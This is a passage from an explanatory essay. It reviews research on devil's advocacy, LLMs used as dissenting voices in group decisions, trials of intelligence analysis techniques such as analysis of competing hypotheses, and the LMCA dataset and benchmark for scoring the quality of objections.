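Nemeth's main explanation is that people engage less with someone who is acting. There is little point in trying to persuade a devil's advocate, who will keep arguing whatever anyone says. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz that real disagreement is like "a smack on the head" that gets people to rethink the issue.

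People also have a good reason to discount an appointed critic. Suppose a colleague objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. An objection from this colleague should multiply the odds that the plan is bad by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), before anyone considers its content. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, good or bad, so the fact that she objects should leave the odds unchanged, and only the content of her objection can count. This cannot fully explain the results of Nemeth and colleagues, because participants who knew that the advocate already held the opposing view had the same reason to take her seriously as they had with the sincere dissenter.

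Discounting may also explain how a role strengthens the original view. Someone who does not expect to change their mind can treat the objections as a debating exercise and think up replies, each of which gives them another reason to keep their view. People who do not believe what they are saying may well argue badly, and weak objections would make this worse because they are easy to answer. Weak arguments cannot explain Nemeth's results, since the script never changed, but they could add to the problem in a real meeting.

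A critic without conviction may still have advantages. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as conflict becomes more intense, and people use devil's advocates partly to avoid falling out. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate* that for judgements such as whether someone is a wrongdoer or a saint, a group needs to reach its conclusion by thinking together, so that it can fully stand behind it. The devil's advocate protects that process by being "in the group but not of it". On this view, the advocate's detachment is part of what makes the role useful. Callard and Nemeth could both be right, because Callard is concerned with who owns the conclusion, while Nemeth's experiments measured how widely people think.

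### Red teams and counter-memos

Nemeth extends these doubts to red teams, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie recommend as a stronger form of devil's advocacy. But Nemeth's experiments tested one person typing scripted arguments, so they are weak evidence about a team that spends weeks trying to break something.

Whether opposition works as a role depends largely on whether a red team can demonstrate what it has found. If it gets into a bank's network, the bank has a weakness, even though the team had no wish to rob anyone. The bank can count the weaknesses found and check that they are fixed. These counts are evidence that the red team's objections were sound, but a comparison between similar organisations would be needed to show that the bank is safer than if it had spent the same money on ordinary inspections. In a war game or a review of business strategy,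 the red team usually cannot demonstrate anything so directly. The losing side can say that a real enemy or competitor would have behaved differently, and may discount the result as people discount a devil's advocate.

Nemeth offers only testimony for a related practice in business. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital researches and chooses a stock, it requires a memo on why the choice is wrong. The memo runs to several pages and takes several days to write, and its author has to answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. Schlitz also asked how the process had influenced the firm's performance, but Nemeth's answer described only the process. Nemeth's claim is plausible, since someone who works on a case for days may come to believe parts of it. An LLM can write such a memo in minutes, but if the benefit comes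 from doing the writing, a firm that used an LLM would lose that benefit.

### LLMs in the role

One attraction of an LLM is that it can oppose a group without risking its standing among colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested GPT-3.5, now long out of date, in this role. They recruited 350 people in 120 groups, each starting with three members, to read profiles of criminal defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. Before the discussion, members saw a prediction from RiskComp, a separate statistical model. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

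Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had an LLM that argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. The LLM either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout, replying whenever someone supported the view it had to oppose.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion improved accuracy, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). With four versions compared to a control group, chance alone can produce at least one result at the usual 5% threshold up to a fifth of the time. Accuracy also improved mainly for the kinds of defendant that RiskComp had been trained on, and no version reliably stopped groups from following RiskComp when it was wrong.

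Arguing against the group's own majority had no reliable effect in either version. Nemeth's theory would predict this, since people tend to defend their own opinion when an appointed critic attacks it, but nobody has to defend RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The LLM's arguments may have been too weak, or the challenge may have lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Chat logs give some support to the first explanation. The LLM sometimes repeated itself or kept raising facts that weren't in the profiles, and people began to ignore it or make fun of it. Newer models should make these mistakes less often.

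How people feel about a discussion is a poor guide to how well they decided. The groups whose LLM argued against RiskComp throughout were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate.

That matters for a later trial, which mostly measured participants' feelings. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice and the junior's a bold one. The seniors decided whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed risky. Each group made two decisions, one about a promotion and one about a contractor. In one of the discussions, an LLM posted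 a counterargument after every eight messages or so, usually as a gentle question.

With the LLM in this role, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained the most. Reported mental workload rose slightly, from 3.93 to 4.12, but the difference was not statistically significant. One junior said that it was no longer "just me who had a different opinion". But a senior said that the LLM was a useful trigger at first and became easier to ignore over time. The decisions had no right answer, so nobody knows whether they improved.

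The same group of researchers had also proposed, in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), that an LLM could present a minority's opinions as its own, to protect people who are afraid to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group had one discussion without an LLM. In the other discussion, half of the groups had an LLM that only posted its own counterarguments. In the remaining groups the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own. The seniors did not know about this. The juniors' average ratings, again out of seven, were:

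| | No LLM | LLM's own counterarguments | LLM also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying juniors' opinions through the LLM was meant to protect them, but it made things worse for them. They also reported more mental demand and time pressure, though their overall workload did not rise significantly. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the LLM and then wait for its next turn. When the seniors ignored the LLM's message, the junior who had supplied the opinion knew it had been ignored.

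Each LLM condition had only 12 juniors. The good result for plain counterarguments is probably not new evidence. The juniors' score for feeling safe has the same average and spread in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the second trial seems to include the groups from the first. The LLM also did not seem to shift many decisions, since about 80% matched the seniors' preference.

### Does an AI's lack of conviction matter?

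In the relay groups, some of the LLM's messages expressed the sincere view of someone in the discussion. The seniors thought these views were the LLM's own, and several gave them less weight as a result. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one told Lee and colleagues. Seniors also noticed that the LLM's position shifted as the group's did. This is inevitable when a system has to oppose whatever most people currently think, and it is an obvious sign that the system has no view of its own. Nemeth believes dissenters are effective partly because they persist.

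These trials cannot show whether people ignored the LLM because it was a machine or because it had been set up to disagree. People may react differently to a machine that has not been set up this way. If a manager types "argue against my plan", the LLM will object to any plan. An objection carries more information when the manager asks "is this a good plan?", at least if the LLM is willing to approve good plans.

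Conviction may also matter less when the critic is a machine. Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with other people, and may have felt that a role-player was wasting their time. Someone who reads an LLM's objections alone may treat them more like a checklist and not expect them to be sincere. The reader also has no colleagues watching to see whether they back down.

Lee and colleagues suggest comparing messages that people believe come from a human with messages they believe come from an AI. A fuller experiment would also vary whether the critic had to object. Groups would work on a task with a right answer, such as the choice of pilot, and all members would start out favouring the same wrong candidate. The researchers would ask an LLM for an open assessment of that choice, separately tell it to object, and keep only the objections that it produced both times. Each group would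 then see the same text, introduced in one of four ways:

- an LLM assessed your choice and was free to approve it;
- an LLM had instructions to object to whatever you chose;
- a person who has seen the facts disagrees with you;
- a person had instructions to object to whatever you chose.

A fifth set of groups would see no objections. If the two LLM introductions led to different results, the role would matter even for a machine. If they led to the same results but the sincere person did better, the problem would be that people discount machines. The researchers would need to record which facts each group discussed and whether it switched to the right candidate. They would also need some groups that start with the right candidate, to see how often objections lead people to abandon a good choice.

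Such an experiment would need about 60 groups in each condition, or roughly 900 people in groups of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of disagreement in the original pilot task (7% against 26%). The difference between an LLM that had to object and one that was free to approve could easily be smaller, and detecting it would then take more groups. The result would be useful because, if freedom to approve makes objections more effective, a good tool should sometimes report that it has no serious objection.

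## Did intelligence analysts' techniques work when tested?

Intelligence agencies also teach devil's advocacy, one of several structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures for making reasoning explicit and countering bias. Some, such as brainstorming, generate considerations, and others help analysts weigh the considerations they already have. An LLM could now carry out most of the steps, so it matters whether the techniques improved judgement when people used them.

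### Why agencies adopted them

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles that its analyst Richards Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986, many of them about biases that mislead analysts. Analysts could choose whether to use Heuer's techniques until after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Part of the case for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about working on Iraqi biological weapons. Official reviews found serious failures of analysis, and in 2004 the US Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use structured techniques. Britain made similar reforms.

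The techniques were mainly meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favourite explanation and to neglect the rest. Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven", though there was little proof at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) mentions one early comparison, by the Air Force sergeant Robert Folker in 2000, which favoured ACH over less formal methods. More than a decade after the law passed, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that US agencies still did not systematically check whether the techniques worked.

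### How ACH works

An analyst who uses ACH goes through eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. Go along each row and mark how consistent that item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
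5. Add up only the negative marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items turned out to mean something else.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Say what future events would show that the conclusion is wrong.

The fifth step is the unusual one, because the analyst ignores any evidence that supports a hypothesis. This is sensible because evidence that fits a favourite explanation often fits the others just as well, so an analyst can collect a great deal of it without learning which explanation is right. Working along the rows also makes the analyst consider every hypothesis before moving on to the next piece of evidence.

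The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper wrote about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as whether a country is building a weapon. One contradictory report rarely refutes such a claim, and supporting evidence can make it much more likely.

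### When the count misleads

Suppose the manager who is hiring a head of support wants to know why complaints have risen. Hypothesis A is that the billing software is faulty, and hypothesis B is that the support team replies too slowly. The manager has three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | A: faulty software | B: slow replies | Likelihood under A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies took slightly longer this month | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 times |
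| Two regular customers say their bills are correct | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 times |
| Nearly all complaints arrive just after bills go out | Consistent | Inconsistent | 20 times |
| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 1 | |

The count favours B, but the two items against A are weak, since the manager would see them almost as often if the software were faulty, while the item against B is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, accounts for this by multiplying the starting odds by how much likelier each item is under one hypothesis than under the other, provided the items are independent. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds on A are 0.8 × 0.8 × 20, or 12.8 to 1, a probability of about 93%. The manager would need 14 such weak items to outweigh the strong one.

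Using −2 for strong inconsistencies does not solve the problem. A and B would tie at −2, and one more weak item against A would put B ahead again. The scores also depend on how freely an analyst uses −2. Suppose several analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three count more heavily against B. All of them give A −5. An analyst who marks each of the three items against B as −2 gives B −6 and prefers A. An analyst who saves −2 for extreme cases marks each of them as −1, gives B −3 and prefers B.

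Some versions of ACH weight the evidence. One software version gives each inconsistency a score between −0.5 and −4, depending on how credible and relevant the analyst thinks the evidence is. If the manager gives the two weak items the lowest weight and the strong item the highest, A scores −1 and B scores −4, which correctly favors A. But the figures on reply times may be credible and relevant and still be weak evidence, because they fit both hypotheses almost equally well. If the manager rates both weak items as fully credible and relevant, each scores −2, and A and B tie again at −4.

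ACH also has no step for base rates. If slow replies cause 20 times as many rises in complaints as faulty software does, B is still more likely in this example, by about 1.6 to 1.

### The trial with 50 analysts

A method can be wrong in theory and still be better than what people do without it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested whether this was true of ACH with 50 UK intelligence analysts who were about to take a training course. They randomly chose 25 to have a half-day of ACH training and then use it on a task. The others did the same task however they liked and had the training afterwards.

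The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had 12 clues, such as which languages the man spoke and whether he wore traditional clothing, and they knew how common each attribute was in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, and the chances for the other three were 31%, 15% and 8%.

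| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of how telling the clues were | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

(The last figure for analysts without ACH covers only the 16 whose working was clear enough to compare.)

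Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did more of what a textbook would recommend, but they were no better at identifying the right tribe than analysts who didn't use it. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that ACH users mostly ignored each tribe's share of the population, which the technique doesn't include a step for considering.

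The trial tested ACH as trained analysts use it, which is not quite how Heuer designed it. Only five of the 25 analysts based their conclusion on inconsistencies alone, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. Strict ACH might have done better or worse. But the analysts had just been trained and were working with written instructions in front of them, so agencies can hardly expect stricter use in daily work.

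The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. The analysts who did not use ACH did better on both measures, though with only 50 people either difference could be due to chance.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each clue was. The average correlation between their ratings and how much each clue really helped to identify the tribe was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But the ACH users who rated the clues best were hardly more accurate about the tribe than other ACH users, while in the group without ACH, analysts who rated the clues well did tend to be more accurate. The researchers had not expected this and want to see it replicated. One possible explanation is that going through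 the evidence row by row teaches people how useful each item is but leaves them with a poor rule for combining the items. If so, a tool could help people understand every consideration better without helping them decide.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The researchers then tried to improve the same judgements with arithmetic. If an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which adds up to 120%, taking five points off each would bring the total to 100%. Such corrections reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9 points, 61% below the original error, and groups of only three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

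These results are less impressive when compared with very simple strategies. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's error after correction. Repeating the population shares would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of 50 analysts combined, but would have picked the wrong tribe as most likely. Much of the improvement came from lowering inflated figures. The same correction reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21.

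But averaging also made the order of the four tribes more accurate. It did not do this for random numbers, so the analysts had some real knowledge. Averaging required no training and no change in how the analysts thought.

### Vaguer evidence

Supporters of ACH can object that real analysts never get exact percentages for 12 clues. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence. Its 227 participants, Canadian graduates who were not professional analysts, judged whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, which might find it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist, and two informants with official reliability grades. About half the participants used the weighted version of ACH.

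These cases had no right answer, so the researchers tested whether people's judgements were consistent. They had first asked all participants what probability they attached to phrases such as "likely" and to each informant grade, and they used each person's answers to calculate what that person should have concluded from the evidence. ACH brought people no closer to those conclusions. With or without it, people were far too cautious, and their probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 100%.

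The cases also came in pairs with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a borderline result. Agencies often defend structured techniques by saying they make analysts more consistent, but the trial found no sign of this.

ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone thinks an informant is right only half the time, the informant's claim that a suspect is a gang member should have no effect on the analysis. But people tended to mark such a claim as more consistent with the gang member hypothesis because it mentioned gang membership. These claims shifted the ACH scores about a third as much as claims that people thought were certainly true. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly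 correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

Karvetski and Mandel suggest that working through the steps of ACH may distract people from the problem itself. If so, ACH would harm the best analysts most, because it would disrupt better thinking, and might still help the worst, but nobody had tested this.

### Was there a bias to correct?

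Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some had read about ACH and the others had read about biases in general. The students could ask six of 24 listed questions, half of which might incriminate the suspect and half of which might clear them. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. The students who had read about ACH also failed to apply it properly, and only about a third of them said they used its table.

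A later experiment looked for the bias in 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. The researchers designed pairs of problems so that people's choices would show how they had weighed the evidence. About 19% relied only on evidence that supported a hypothesis, which is the mistake that ACH aims to prevent. Another 15% relied only on evidence against a hypothesis, as ACH recommends, and 66% used both. In another pair of problems, the researchers changed the evidence's credibility in a way that should have changed the answer. Nearly everyone who had used both kinds of evidence switched, compared with a third of those who had relied only on evidence against a hypothesis. That group had nine people, so the figure is very rough.

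The same researchers also tested the layout of the table with 161 people at a British university, mostly students. Some saw ACH's usual table, some saw the same table with hypotheses in rows instead of columns, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. People who saw hypotheses in rows were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. This layout lets a reader go through all the evidence on one hypothesis before starting on the next. The usual table is designed to have analysts check each piece of evidence against every hypothesis before moving on, so that they do not concentrate on their favourite. The test used one problem with two hypotheses, so it does not settle which layout is best, but the usual one had no advantage.

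### What the reviews found

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is the main evidence that the techniques work. Coulthart evaluated 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This fits the complaints example, where an unweighted count fails but a weighted one can succeed.

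Coulthart wrote before the larger trials, and earlier tests of ACH were tiny. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Another had nine groups of three students, but all of them used ACH, so there was no comparison group. These studies mostly measured bias, not whether people reached the right answer.

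A later review of six experiments concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, and it advised agencies not to require analysts to use it. Another recent review found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. The support for devil's advocacy comes mainly from comparisons with having no critic. Brainstorming works best when people list ideas alone and then pool them, which produces more ideas than having the same number of people talk in a room. Coulthart likewise found that meeting face to face made people less creative.

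The later trials of ACH should count for more than the earlier evidence because they were larger, assigned people at random and compared ACH with using no technique. However, several shared some of the same researchers, so independent replications would be valuable, and none followed analysts through weeks of real work.

The techniques may still have a benefit that these trials could not detect. In a small pilot study, Artner and colleagues compared published intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. This is weak evidence, because analysts may choose the techniques for broader questions, and covering more outcomes does not make a forecast more accurate. But the finding concerns ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses, which the trials hardly tested. The analysts in the tribe task knew there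 were four tribes, and everyone in the graffiti task knew there were two possibilities.

Despite the results, ACH still has enthusiastic supporters. The forensic scientist Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, calls it one of the most underused tools in criminal investigation and tells students to generate five or seven hypotheses. Analysts are more divided. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Those who did were more likely to have been trained in them and to consider them valuable, while time pressure made no clear difference. How widely a technique is used is therefore weak evidence of whether it works, and the same would be true of an AI tool.

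### What this means for AI tools

An LLM could fill in an ACH table with seven hypotheses and 30 pieces of evidence in seconds, and it might add a hypothesis that the analyst had missed. But the trials suggest that the weak point is how people combine the evidence, and a longer table makes that harder. The LLM would help more by asking how much likelier each item is under one hypothesis than another, pointing out items that come from the same source, and multiplying the ratios. The answer would still depend on someone's estimates. In the example of the manager's complaints, if the strong item were only 1.5 times likelier under A instead of 20 times, the odds would fall from 12.8:1 to roughly even.

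Efforts to correct one bias can also produce its opposite. Training against overconfidence carries this risk, because research on real intelligence forecasts has found that analysts were underconfident. They might, for example, have said 70% when they could have said 85%, and their forecasts became more accurate when researchers made them more extreme. An LLM that raised doubts about every forecast would have made these analysts worse, and it would help them only if it could tell good forecasts from bad ones, which is different from being more or less confident in general.

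A tool that lists only objections has the same flaw as ACH's fifth step. Suppose the manager asks an LLM for objections to each of the three candidates. The most experienced one has 20 years of work to criticise and gets nine objections, while a newcomer with a one-page CV gets three. If the manager picks the candidate with the fewest objections, the job goes to the person the manager knows least about. The manager could avoid this by also asking what counts in each candidate's favour and which objections would apply to almost anyone.

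## How can the quality of an objection be scored?

If we only count the objections to each candidate, a typing error in a covering letter matters as much as a lack of relevant experience, so somebody has to grade each objection. Researchers have developed several ways to do this without testing any users, which makes comparing LLMs much quicker and cheaper. A trial that measures people's decisions may need hundreds of participants, and the LLM may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

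### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The most developed method uses LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of position texts, objections to them and experts' ratings of those objections. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built it for what they call conceptual questions (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). These questions have no right answer that anyone can look up and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Most questions in philosophy are like this, as are many about the future of AI.

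LMCA relies on the premise that people can agree on how good an argument is even when they cannot agree on the conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Bob could object that most people think the means also matter, such as whether saving five people involves pushing one person to their death. Or he could object that the theory breaks down if the amount of welfare in the universe is infinite. Utilitarians and their critics can probably agree that the objection about pushing someone attacks a more central part of the theory, and that the objection about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited the theory to finite cases. Raters therefore always judge an objection against a particular text.

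The history of philosophy gives the premise some support. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides agree that many of the same arguments are important. The premise works less well when a text depends entirely on a disputed claim. If an argument assumes that God exists and the objection is simply that God does not, raters have to take a side.

By August 2026, LMCA had 560 position texts, 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The texts cover topics such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the objections, and others rated some of them independently. For a short text and objection, a rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters give seven scores between 0 and 1:

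| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The objection completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the objection is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell exactly what the objection is |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the text contributes to the criticism |
| Single issue | The objection makes only one point |
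| Overall | The objection refutes the position and has no other serious faults |

Multiplying an objection's centrality by its strength gives the fraction by which it should reduce someone's belief in the position. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so an objection that attacks only X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the objection is half convincing, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

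To get the overall score, raters adjust this product for insight, clarity, errors and padding. False statements lower an objection's correctness but not necessarily its strength. An objection with nine bad arguments and one decisive one keeps the full strength of the decisive one. That seems right for a source of considerations, since one good point may be all the user needs. But the user has to find it, so a perfect refutation in a muddled text full of errors might get only 0.5 overall.

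### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One text in LMCA concerns the claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that no moral conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, and the text maintains that both premises are descriptive.

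The objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought" is mistaken, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could still accept it. A better objection is that the hidden "ought" is in premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim.

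Three raters scored both objections:

| | "Ought" is in premise 1 | "Ought" is in premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The mistaken objection gets full marks for centrality because the counterexample would fail if premise 1 contained a moral claim. Its overall score is still about 0 because premise 1 contains no such claim.

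These are fair ratings of the two arguments, but they don't account for what a reader might do next. Suppose someone has accepted the counterexample and then reads the objection that premise 1 contains an "ought". They look again, see that the word appears only inside a report of a belief, and reject the objection. But they may now wonder how a report of a belief could lead to a moral conclusion. Premise 2 is the only other place to look, and it is the right one, so the objection helped them even though it failed.

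Other readers may accept the objection and stop there. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, did this when Cooper and colleagues asked it to rate the objection, giving it 0.9 overall and agreeing that premise 1 brought in a moral claim. A person who did the same would correctly reject the counterexample but misunderstand why it fails, and might be fooled by a similar argument later. Whether the objection does more good than harm depends on how many readers react in each way, which expert ratings cannot measure.

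### Comparing a model's ratings with the experts'

Researchers mainly use LMCA to test how well a model judges objections. One of the measures that Cooper and colleagues propose checks whether the model ranks objections to the same text in the same order as an expert. Take two objections, i and j. Let e be the expert's overall rating and m the model's, and suppose the expert prefers i, so that e(i) > e(j). The model's loss for this pair is:

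- 0 if m(i) > m(j), so the model also prefers i;
- e(i) − e(j) if m(i) < m(j), so the model prefers j;
- half of e(i) − e(j) if m(i) = m(j), so the model has no preference.

The loss is averaged over all pairs of objections to each text, and then over all texts. If the expert gave two objections 0.45 and 0.43, preferring the wrong one adds a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. Preferring the wrong Aunt Dahlia objection adds a loss of 1.00 by Cooper's ratings. In the 2025 tests, random ratings had an average loss of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

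A model can do well on this measure even if its ratings are far too high. Opus 4's rating of 0.9 for the mistaken objection would cost nothing if it gave the better one 0.95. Such a model could choose the best objection from a list, but could not warn the user that even the best one was worthless. Another measure therefore compares the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the size of the difference between the expert's score and the model's, the loss is:

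0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

(If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight, because the other ratings mean little when nobody can tell what the objection is.) Opus 4 also gave the mistaken objection 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness, while Cooper gave it 0 for both. Opus 4's total loss on this objection is 0.73, made up of 0.45 for the overall score, 0.18 for centrality times strength and 0.10 for correctness. GPT-5's average loss was 0.211.

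LMCA scores now use a simpler measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, describes it as 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings.

### Do the experts agree?

To test agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. On the measure that compares the ratings themselves, where 0 is a perfect match, raters' initial scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13. Their scores after discussion differed from it by 0.06 to 0.07, and GPT-5's by 0.17.

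Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the text or the objection differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. One that remained concerned an objection to the argument that poverty does not make people less free, because nobody is actively interfering with them. The objection was that it would be odd to call a person unfree if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because raters differed over how compelling they found this comparison. Raters ended up largely agreeing about the strength of another objection, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is what we would expect if LMCA's premise is correct, but it is a single case.

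Agreement after hours of discussion is weaker evidence than agreement beforehand, because people may wear each other down. But the raters' initial scores were already closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. A more serious limitation is that the raters came from a small circle of researchers with similar interests. Philosophers with different training might find other comparisons compelling, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters could have produced different results.

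### Scoring objections that a model writes

An LLM that supplies considerations has to write good objections as well as recognise them. LMCA can test this with two models. Suppose a text already has three rated objections. Model A writes a fourth, and model B rates it after reading the rubric, the three existing objections and their ratings. For the Aunt Dahlia text, experts rejected the objection to premise 1, so model B should give a low rating if model A repeats the same mistake in different words.

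Cooper and colleagues report that model B's ratings are fairly accurate. The rated examples probably help most when the new objection resembles an old one. Users would most value an objection that nobody has thought of, but model B would have less guidance when rating it.

These scores do not yet count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. The index uses only the part of LMCA that tests how well a model judges objections, and this makes up 60% of the total. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about decision theory. A score of 0 on the index is equivalent to random guessing, and 100 is a perfect score on every part.

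The highest score in August 2026 was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. They expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the total, because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy. The other 40% has a ceiling of 100. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

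Training on the ratings can also turn a weaker model into a good judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, to rate an objection from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Training closed about half the gap between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on objections it had not seen. The researchers tried longer training in one case, and the ranking loss fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve.

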